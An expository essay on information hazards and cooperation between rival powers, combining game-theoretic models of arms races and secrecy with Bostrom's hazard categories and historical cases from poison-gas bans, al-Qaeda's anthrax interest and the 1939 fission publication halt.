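# Information hazards and cooperation between powerful rivals

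## Why rivals can miss a restraint that both want

Powerful rivals sometimes compete over something that endangers them both, such as a new weapon or a technology that neither can yet control. Cooperation between such rivals usually means joint restraint, in which each holds back on condition that the other does too. Neither side will hold back without some information about what the other is doing, but the side that receives this information may disbelieve it, leak it or use it to get ahead. An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads or may spread.

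The rivals here are states, and companies that build technology on which states' power depends. Suppose two of them are racing, and both would be better off if both slowed down. Rivals in this position often fail to agree to slow down. Political scientists know this puzzle best from the study of war. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because fighting is costly for every side, rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war, yet wars recur. An unwanted race raises the same question of why the parties don't make a deal beforehand.

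### Two games that differ by one number

The two powers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves or to race. Neither sees the other's decision before making its own. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Joint restraint gives each side 4, and a full race gives each side 2. If only one side restrains itself, it gets 0 and its rival gets 3. A lone lead has value, but less than the safety of joint restraint. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will restrain itself too. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a rabbit. In the reading Jervis (1978)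 gives in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the stag stands for disarmament and the rabbit for keeping one's arms while others give theirs up.

A's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B's restraint. If A restrains itself, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 4*p*. If A races, it averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint does at least as well as racing only if *p* is at least 2/3. At 60 per cent, restraint averages 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A will race even though it thinks B will probably hold back and prefers joint restraint to any other outcome. B can reason the same way.

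A power with no idea what its rival will do might treat racing and restraint as equally likely, in which case racing has the higher expected payoff, 2.5 to 2. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls the worse of the two stable outcomes "risk-dominant" when the two payoffs for defecting (here, racing) add up to more than the two for cooperating, as they do in this case (3 + 2 against 4 + 0). A more cautious rule is to pick the action with the least bad worst case, which is also racing (2 against 0). That rule suits contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but it makes less sense against a rival who may be happy to see you do well.

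Jervis listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely: larger gains from joint restraint, a smaller loss for the side that restrains itself alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the other, a more harmful race, and a stronger expectation that the other will cooperate. In the table, moving any one of the four payoffs by a single point in the helpful direction (4 to 5, 0 to 1, 3 to 2, or 2 to 1) lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Jervis gave most weight to the payoff of 0, which a state gets when it restrains itself and its rival does not. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait and see what the rival does. His example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about the size of this payoff. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time, while advocates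 thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

If the 3 becomes a 5, a lone lead is worth more than joint restraint. If B restrains itself, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever the value of *p*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a race. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess against the other.

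The two games call for different remedies. In the stag hunt, good evidence of B's restraint solves A's problem, because once *p* passes 2/3, holding back is A's own best choice and needs no enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence doesn't help, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain of B's restraint. The payoffs have to change. A penalty of 2 on any side that races alone would reduce its payoff from 5 to 3, but that only turns the game into a stag hunt, where the two powers still need to trust each other.

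Rivals who expect to keep meeting can sometimes supply the penalty themselves, as the mathematician John Nash pointed out in comments on Flood's draft. A player can cooperate until the other defects, and defect from then on. If the game has no fixed end, two players who both follow this rule have no reason to abandon it. With the payoffs above, a breach gains 1 point once (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 points in every later round (2 instead of 4), so keeping the bargain is worthwhile as long as each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. That condition is mild, but it is enough only if each side can see what the other did and the first breach does not settle the contest, as it might in a race whose winner gains lasting dominance.

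The border between the two games is not sharp. As the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 towards 4, the confidence each power needs in the other's restraint before restraining itself rises from 2/3 towards certainty. At a payoff of 3.9, it is about 95 per cent. Two powers that are formally in a stag hunt may therefore find it nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

Real rivals have to guess at the payoffs, and they can guess badly. Jervis reprinted a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would be much worse off if Russia alone built a line, while if both built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. It concluded that building was better on balance. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis noted that this omission strongly biased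 the analysis.

The present argument about slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the payoff for restraint alone. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on the limits of pacing, or holding development to the speed at which safety work advances. Amodei wrote that if American firms slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* expects a smaller loss. It estimates that Chinese developers trail by six to seven months and would trail by 13 to 14 if they could not follow closely behind American work, so a slower leader also leaves them less to follow. The article concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. In the first game,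 that amounts to raising the payoff for restraint alone from 0 to 2 or more, which makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. These are estimates about a policy nobody has tried, and the article allows for counterarguments. Better estimates might not settle the matter, since nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough.

### What each side knows about the other

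Private information is what one party knows about itself and its rival does not know. In Fearon's account it concerns military capabilities and the willingness to fight, and leaders can have reason to misrepresent both to get a better deal. The payoffs themselves may also be private, and this alone can prevent a bargain. Suppose A and B both have the payoffs of the stag hunt, but each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other values a lone lead at 5 and would therefore race no matter what. Each can then put the probability of the other's restraint at no more than 60 per cent, which is below the 2/3 needed for restraint to be worthwhile. Both race and get 2, although both would have got 4 if they had held back.

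Rivals that both want restraint can still miss it if each learns what the other wants only in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the teacher will be late, but each may think that she alone knows it. Once a student says so aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Rivals in a stag hunt need something close to common knowledge. If A's spies report that B wants joint restraint, A still has to consider whether B knows that A wants it too. If A suspects that B is in doubt, A must expect B to race, and so had better race as well. Open declarations can therefore matter even when they contain nothing new to either side, but only if each side believes the other's, and rivals have good reasons not to.

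### How one side's safety alarms the other

Even when neither side wants conquest, suspicion can also grow out of what each does to protect itself. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) wrote that where groups live side by side without being united under a higher authority, each gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats.

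Jervis contrasted relations between states with life inside a well-run country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size threatened every state with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off, whatever the British intended.

Suppose, in the table, that A takes a precaution that raises its payoff for restraint alone from 0 to 1. A now needs only a 1/2 chance that B will show restraint before it does the same, and it sees itself as easier to deal with. But if the same precaution leaves B more exposed, lowering B's payoff for restraint alone from 0 to −1, B becomes less willing to restrain itself and needs a 3/4 chance of A's restraint instead of 2/3. Complaining may not help either. Jervis observed that when a hunter voices doubts about the others, they expect him to desert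 and become more likely to desert first.

### Bargains with no one to enforce them

In principle, a court or regulator can hold two companies under one government to a bargain. No such authority stands above rival states, or above companies whose governments are rivals. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning that no one can police agreements, not that there is general disorder. Recent dealings between the United States and China over AI are an example. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November the US Treasury Secretary said that the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. If either side breaks this understanding,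 only the other can respond. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement, and President Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Without an enforcer, rivals cannot bind themselves to keep promises they will later benefit from breaking, which is known as the commitment problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of a rising state that would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its weaker neighbour once it is strong. The neighbour would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the neighbour may choose to fight now, while it still can.

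In the prisoner's dilemma, the commitment problem exists from the start because each side gains a point by breaking its word if the other keeps the bargain. The problem can arise later in the stag hunt, where a promise of restraint is safe as long as a lone lead is worth 3. A technical breakthrough or a new government could raise that value to 5, and, as Jervis stressed, leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to the same path. A rival that foresees such a change has reason to doubt even a sincere promise today.

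Fearon argued that the lack of an enforcer does not explain why two states fail to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. He was responding to the political theorist Kenneth Waltz, who held that under anarchy "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it", and he raised the same objection to the security dilemma as an explanation for war. Fearon proposed that private information, combined with the incentive to misrepresent it, can prevent states from recognizing such a bargain, and that a commitment problem can prevent them from securing it. He found a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, less convincing, and Powell (2006) later argued that such cases are really commitment problems too.

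Fearon was explaining war, and he accepted Jervis's point that anarchy and the security dilemma may well foster arms races. His objection still applies in part to those races. The stag hunt also has no enforcer, yet joint restraint is stable once each side expects it of the other. Two powers that fail to reach it in a stag hunt lack sufficient reason to expect restraint from each other, and information could in principle provide that reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, information helps only if it also lets someone punish a breach.

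## What an information hazard is when the parties are rivals

Evidence that would persuade a rival to hold back may also help it win. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and classified dangers of this kind. His definition covers true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The harm may never happen. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, gives the example of a paper on a technology that looks dangerous, which can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. It also warns against using the label without a specific reason to expect harm, for instance by applying it to all of biology.

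Suppose A boasts of a weapon it does not have, and B spends a fortune on defences against it. A falsehood has harmed B, and Bostrom set such harms aside. But it is true that A does not have the weapon, and A is in danger if B finds out.

Secrecy is only one possible response to an information hazard. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. A government can also reduce funding for dangerous kinds of research, or publish more when the danger comes from people having only part of the information. Secrecy can also increase the danger, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

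Bostrom gave embarrassment its own category of information hazard, but information that embarrasses a government does not necessarily threaten its security. If A's missile fails in a test, A may hide the failure to save face, or to keep B from learning that A's missiles are unreliable. The two motives can be hard to separate when rivals also compete for prestige. Bostrom suggested that the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan lasted longer because leaders feared that admitting defeat would damage their country's reputation.

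### How information reaches a rival

The most obvious kind of dangerous information is data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Sometimes a general idea is dangerous even without the details. A well-prepared team that hears of the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb can work out much of the rest, and if it knows that someone has already succeeded, it also knows that the effort is not hopeless.

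An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing notice to a dangerous idea, even one already published. It arises because a would-be attacker has many possibilities to search through. Suppose a group could pursue any of 100 kinds of weapon, only one of which would suit it, and it can investigate five. Its chance of finding the right one is 5 per cent. If its enemy's public worries narrow the list to ten, and the right one is among them, the chance rises to 50 per cent, even though the group could have found everything it learned in a library. Bostrom pointed out that defenders' conclusions therefore become more useful to an attacker as the defenders get better at identifying their own worst weaknesses.

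Conduct can also give information away. Bostrom used the term "signalling hazard" for cases where an act or statement reveals some hidden quality of whoever is behind it. If A suddenly moves all its specialists in one field to a closed site, B can guess what A considers important without obtaining any data or hearing a new idea. Companies face a related risk, because a competitor may be able to copy how a firm organises its work without seeing a document.

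### Whom the information endangers

An enemy hazard is the risk that an enemy grows stronger by obtaining information. Military research creates many such risks, because developing a weapon also produces knowledge that spies may steal or observers may infer. Bostrom suggested that the United States might do well not to develop electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies on electronics unusually heavily. A competitiveness hazard is similar, but the competitor need not intend any harm. An arms manufacturer may hire another firm's engineers only to win the next contract, but what those engineers know still weakens the firm they left.

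Information can sometimes harm the side that obtains it. One example is a commitment hazard, the risk that learning something will make it harder to commit credibly to a course of action. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer swerve reliably, so the other driver has a strong reason to swerve first. If the blindfolded driver could see the road again, he would lose this advantage.

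Nuclear threats can work in a similar way. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war outright, but A can threaten to start a skirmish that might escalate into one. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose A finds out how it would behave in such a crisis, and B knows that A has found out. B can reason that if A expected to launch its missiles, it would be less likely to start the skirmish. The threat is therefore evidence that A expects to stop short of nuclear war, so B has less reason to yield. Bostrom thought similar considerations may have led both superpowers to keep their plans somewhat ambiguous during the Cold War.

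A knowing-too-much hazard is the risk of becoming a target because of what one knows. When Stalin's wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, died in 1932, apparently by suicide, the official explanation was appendicitis. The people who had found her body were in grave danger, and two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate were later sentenced to death in a supposedly unrelated trial. A state that locates its rival's hidden missiles may run a similar risk, because a rival that finds out may decide to use the missiles before it loses them.

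Whether a fact is hazardous depends on whose interests are at stake. In one of Bostrom's examples, the police learn where a criminal is hiding. That is a hazard from the criminal's point of view, but Bostrom would not class it as a risk overall if it is right to arrest him. Rivals seldom share a standpoint from which to judge the overall risk. Proof that one rival is cheating on an arms limit endangers that rival and protects the other, while a recipe for a cheap weapon that any small group could build endangers both.

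The damage also depends on who learns the fact. Suppose both sides in the previous section's stag hunt believe a lone lead is worth 3 and trust each other enough to hold back. In fact, a recent discovery has made it worth 5, and either side will race if it learns this.

| Who learns of the discovery | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Only A | 5 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 5 |
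| Both | 2 | 2 |

If both sides learn of the discovery, both lose, even though neither has stolen anything from the other. Both would do better if neither investigated. But if each suspects what it would find, A does better by investigating whether or not B does (5 rather than 4 if B doesn't, 2 rather than 0 if B does), and the same is true for B. The decision whether to investigate is then itself a prisoner's dilemma.

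### Whether a leader can innovate too fast

A country that leads in military technology may expect its discoveries to leak eventually, but hope to stay a few steps ahead by steadily making new ones. Bostrom argued that this strategy can be a mistake.

1. The leader is already so superior that it faces little serious threat, so a longer lead would make it only slightly safer.
2. Leakage may grow with the gap between the two countries. Perhaps nobody can keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond what the enemy already has.
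3. In that case, faster innovation does not lengthen the lead. It only speeds up the development of new weapons on both sides.
4. More advanced weapons may make wars more destructive, so the leader would be safer if it slowed down.

The argument does not depend on the new weapons favouring the weaker side, on their cost, or on the chance to build international trust. By this reasoning, a country that dominates in conventional weapons might end up worse off if it rushed to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could have built one.

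The claim about leakage needs to be stronger, because a leader can extend its lead by innovating faster even if leakage grows with the gap. Suppose that in each decade leaks let the follower gain as many generations as it is currently behind. A leader that innovates at one generation per decade will settle at a lead of one generation, because at that distance the follower advances just as fast. A leader that innovates at two generations per decade will settle at a lead of two, although the follower still gets each weapon ten years after the leader. If leakage grows with the square of the gap, the leader must innovate four times as fast to double its lead. Extra speed gains the leader nothing only if the lead has a hard ceiling, such as Bostrom's single generation.

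Bostrom offered the ceiling as a possibility and gave no measurements. Leaks may well increase with the gap, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. A secret with many holders is hard to keep whatever the gap. But a follower can be too far behind to use what it obtains. The idea of a fission bomb is enough only for a country with the physicists and factories to build one, so beyond some point useful leaks might decrease as the gap widens.

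A leader may also find it hard to know that it is safe. Many of the scientists who built the American atomic bomb joined the project because they feared that Hitler might get one first. The fear proved unfounded, but Bostrom himself considered it reasonable given what was known when the project began. And if the follower would develop the next generation of weapons through its own research at about the same time, a leader that pauses loses its advantage without preventing the weapons from being built. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would have less to follow if American ones slowed down depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following. The claim that later weapons are more destructive fits the step from fission to fusion bombs, but not every advance, since some mainly help defenders.

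Bostrom added a second version for technologies that eventually reach a limit, as he thought the hydrogen bomb might have done for deterrence. Suppose five generations remain and the lead can never exceed one. The leader reaches the limit in 50 years at one generation per decade, or in 25 years at two. Its rival then catches up. To stay ahead for as long as possible, the leader should therefore advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. This version does not require the new weapons to be more destructive, but it still assumes that the follower advances mainly by copying.

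### True information that ends cooperation

True information can also destroy an arrangement that benefits both sides. Bostrom defines a norm hazard as the risk that information will upset the shared expectations on which a norm depends. Honest people may prosper where few officials take bribes but lose out where most do, so an accurate report of widespread bribery can make corruption worse.

Restraint in a stag hunt has the same weakness. Suppose A will restrain itself only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that B will too, and it currently puts that chance at 70 per cent. A then hears a true report that a third power has broken a similar bargain. If A lowers its estimate to 60 per cent, it will race, even though B's intentions have not changed.

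An unveiling hazard arises where a practice depends on shared ignorance. Insurance is the usual example, since people who knew they would never need it would not buy it. Rivals, too, may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour. At the 1925 Geneva conference that produced a ban on chemical warfare, the delegates already knew whom an American proposal to ban exports of poison gas would favour. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) describes their objection that it would put countries unable to make their own gas at an enormous disadvantage.

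Bostrom also applied the idea to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint can last as long as neither side knows when the game will end. Suppose both then learn that there will be exactly ten rounds. In round ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so both race. Both can foresee this, so holding back in round nine can't secure restraint in round ten, and they race in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With the payoffs used earlier, each side ends up with 20 points instead of the 40 that ten rounds of restraint would have given.

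For cooperation to unravel completely, each side must expect the other to follow this reasoning all the way, and Bostrom claimed only that it can happen. But true information can do damage even if neither side learns the exact date. When a single breach ends cooperation for good, restraint requires at least a one in three chance of another round, and the sides may learn that the chance has fallen below that. At one in two, keeping the bargain is worth 8 points on average and breaking it 7. If a reliable forecast that one side is close to a decisive breakthrough reduces the chance to one in four, keeping the bargain is worth about 5.3 points and breaking it about 5.7.

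### Demonstrations, warnings and bans

A public demonstration that a weapon works is a hard case for the definition, because the weapon itself also does harm. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 created an information hazard by showing the rest of the world that a fission bomb was possible, but the deaths they caused were not part of that hazard. The information was an enemy hazard for the United States, whose rivals now knew that such a project could succeed. But knowing a rival's strength can also prevent a war if, as Fearon argued, states sometimes fight because they misjudge each other's capabilities.

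A demonstration can also spur a rival on. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, and Bostrom described the American Apollo programme as a direct response to the embarrassment Sputnik caused. By revealing its capability, the Soviet Union gained prestige but also gave the United States a reason to try harder.

It is hard to warn people about a danger, or to ban it, without naming it. Delegates to the League of Nations, the international organisation founded after the First World War, faced this difficulty in the early 1920s. Zanders recounts that in 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, wanted to call on scientists to publish their research on poison gas. He argued that gas would become impracticable as a weapon if every nation had the knowledge. A League committee replied that it could suggest no way to get scientists to publish. Cecil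 then proposed a report on the effects of future chemical weapons that would omit secrets and anything readers might misuse. In Bostrom's terms, he tried to avoid spreading hazardous data but accepted an attention hazard. In making his case, Cecil also raised the prospect of germ warfare, for the first time in the League's public records.

The experts the League consulted doubted that germs would make useful weapons, because nobody could measure or confine their spread, but they thought scientific progress might change this. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their development or stockpiling.

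The protocol may have drawn Shiro Ishii to biological weapons. Ishii was the Japanese army doctor who led Unit 731, a secret unit that killed prisoners in experiments and spread plague in China. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program*, repeats the claim that the signing of the protocol first convinced Ishii that such weapons were needed. If this is true, the ban drew attention to the weapons it prohibited. The claim is plausible, but Tsuneishi, a leading specialist on the unit, introduces it only with "It is said" and cites no document. Ishii also spent two years visiting American and European research facilities before his laboratory opened in 1932, so he could have become interested during those visits.

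The evidence about al-Qaeda is better. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of its leaders, sent a message about biological and chemical weapons to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent warnings about how simple they were to produce. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997, Cohen had held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Al-Qaeda's programme began in May 1999, the month after the message.

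This is a participant's account of an attention hazard, written privately to a colleague. But al-Qaeda might have pursued such weapons without the warnings. Osama bin Laden had already declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Both explanations could be right if the Tokyo attack aroused a general interest in such weapons and the American warnings directed it towards germs.

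The case fits Bostrom's definition only in part, because the belief that these weapons were simple to produce was largely false. Al-Qaeda began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the first scientist it recruited could not obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money but acquired only a harmless vaccine strain. To the extent that American officials exaggerated how easy the weapons were to make, al-Qaeda was responding to false information. The information that was both true and hazardous was that a germ attack could kill many people and would be hard to defend against. Al-Zawahiri's experience also supports the doubt about how much leaked information helps a follower that is far behind. He had read a book on the subject and collected references to scientific articles, but he still lacked a usable strain.

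### When the label excuses secrecy

An official who wants to hide something can always call it hazardous, because almost any fact could harm somebody in some circumstances. Bostrom's categories are broad enough to include telling someone the result of a football match they have not watched yet. Bostrom quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that many insiders get their power mainly from access to classified information, so it is unsurprising that they see publication as a danger to national security. Kantrowitz also argued that a country would be militarily stronger if it practised openness, at least in peacetime, even if its rivals did not.

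Bostrom catalogued harms without weighing them against benefits. He did not try to establish how common or serious the harms are, and he wrote that the dangers of ignorance are often greater than those of knowledge. Calling something an information hazard therefore gives one reason against spreading it, which other reasons may outweigh. Zanders credits the Geneva Protocol with laying the foundations for the later elimination of chemical and biological weapons, even if it did catch Ishii's attention.

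This defends the paper, but not everyone who uses its terms. Outsiders often cannot check a claim that some fact is too dangerous to publish, because insiders are withholding the evidence. They can still ask who might learn the fact and what harm that party could then do. If officials can answer only that disclosure would embarrass them, they have not described a threat to security. Bostrom also acknowledged that one of his own categories, the norm hazard, supports openness. He wrote that it is perhaps the strongest argument for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry, because people who allow themselves convenient exceptions to truthfulness may weaken the norm for everyone.

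## Why a secret held by many tends to get out

A government with good reason to keep a secret still depends on everyone who knows it to stay quiet. Suppose each of *n* holders independently has a 5 per cent chance of disclosing the secret. The probability that all of them stay quiet is 0.95ⁿ, so the probability that the secret gets out is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 40 per cent for ten holders and 64 per cent for 20. To bring the risk for 20 holders down to 10 per cent, each holder's chance of disclosing it would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the original figure.

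Real holders' choices are linked, and some holders are more likely to talk than others. If all 20 would talk only in the same circumstances, the risk of a leak would remain at 5 per cent. But if one were certain to talk and the other 19 never would, the secret would certainly get out, even though the average risk per holder would still be 5 per cent.

### When well-meaning holders disagree

Some people disclose a secret deliberately because they believe it will do good. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed why this happens too often. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the one who views the act most favourably decides for everyone.

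In their model, releasing the secret has a true value to the common good, which is negative if release would do harm. Each holder estimates this value with a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and releases the secret if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1, a holder releases the secret only after overestimating the value by more than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The formula for the chance of a leak also gives the chance that at least one holder makes this mistake.

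| Number of holders | Risk of escape if each has a 5% chance of leaking | Risk of release if each acts on an estimate and the true value is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16% |
| 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 5 | 23% | 58% |
| 10 | 40% | 82% |
| 20 | 64% | 97% |

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. As the group grows, the average of the estimates becomes more reliable, but the highest estimate, which determines whether the secret gets out, tends to rise further above the truth. Economists see a similar problem in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

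Bostrom and colleagues proposed three remedies, two of which rely on the holders' own judgement. The holders can share their evidence and reasoning, although this helps little when sharing the information is the act in dispute. Each holder can also correct their own estimate without talking to the others, by asking how good releasing the secret looks if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In an example where the true value of release varies around zero, one of two holders should act only if they estimate that value at more than 0.54, and one of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. With four holders and a true value of −1, using a threshold of 1 instead of zero cuts the risk of release from about 50 per cent to 9. If the true value is +1, somebody still releases the secret 94 per cent of the time.

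The remaining remedy is to let the group decide, even if some members disagree. A majority vote among five holders would release the harmful secret only 3 per cent of the time, instead of 58 per cent. Where a vote is impossible, each holder can try to predict the result and act on it.

Deference can also suppress information that people ought to have. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to them presumably thought a leak would be wrong, so if he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the mavericks whose actions turned out well and forget the rest, and that the imagined electorate could include outsiders. But outsiders cannot judge documents they have not seen, so a leaker would have to guess their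 verdict, and an optimist about the leak will probably guess that they would agree. If the vote is limited to insiders who all share an interest in hiding a failure, they will err in the same direction, and a majority vote will not correct the error. Bostrom and colleagues concede that more conformity makes matters worse where a group already leans too far against acting alone.

The same arithmetic applies to agreements that any party can block. Suppose four states must all ratify a treaty whose true value is +1, and each judges it with the same random error. There is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one will reject it by mistake.

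### Trusting the negotiator but not the organisation

A negotiator who learns a rival's secret usually has to share it with colleagues at home. Superiors need to know why they should accept a bargain, and engineers need to check the claims behind it. Suppose ten people in state A know a secret, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of disclosing it. A then shares it with a negotiator from state B whom it trusts completely. If the negotiator briefs 20 colleagues who are as discreet as A's own people, the risk of a leak rises from 40 to 79 per cent. A may therefore refuse to share the secret even though it trusts the negotiator.

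B's colleagues can also harm A by using the secret themselves, even if they never leak it. The unilateralist's curse arises even when everyone wants the common good, and people who work for a rival have other motives as well. B could promise to tell only two or three people, but they may lack the skill to check what A has told them. A could instead give the secret to a trusted third party, which would keep it from B, but the third party's staff could also leak or misuse it.

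Limiting the number of people who hold a secret also has drawbacks at home. Vannevar Bush, who pushed the American atomic bomb programme into production, warned President Truman in September 1945 that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. In the letter, which Grace reproduces in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Bush argued for international collaboration.

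### Choosing what to disclose, and to whom

Most holders of dangerous biological knowledge are researchers who mean no harm and whose careers depend on publishing. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) advises them to consider the danger before they begin the work, because a public quarrel over whether to suppress finished results can create an attention hazard. It also advises them to work out how much the information would add to what good and bad actors already have, and then to disclose it in the way that most favours the good ones. For example, they could check who gets access, or publish a result without pointing out how someone could misuse it.

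Secrecy can hold back people working on defences. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence, so fewer laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the organism, their tests contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues thought at least limited disclosure might have been better in this case. They thought publishing a 2001 paper on mousepox, a relative of smallpox, needed a stronger justification, because a genetic change that let the virus kill vaccinated mice might also help someone make a vaccine-resistant smallpox.

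Whether to hide a fact also depends on who is likely to misuse it. If the only adversaries are a few highly capable ones, there is less reason to hide something that is easy to discover, because they probably know it already or soon will. The same fact may be dangerous in the hands of many less capable groups that could not have found it themselves. So a state might safely tell a powerful rival something it should not publish, provided the rival's organisation can keep it from everyone else. Lewis and colleagues support their advice with argument and three cases, but they do not measure how often openness or secrecy backfires.

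### One refusal in 1939

In early 1939 a few physicists tried to organise a voluntary halt to publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to join the halt. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart pieced together what happened from letters, telegrams and interviews.

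On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about the danger and said a telegram might follow. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. No telegram had come by March, when Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

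Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay. When he heard about the French article, he concluded there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

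On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf sent Halban a telegram with a more detailed plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and another American group working on fission agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. Joliot answered that it was best "to publish now". On 22 April *Nature* published his group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the Columbia group stopped holding back its own papers.

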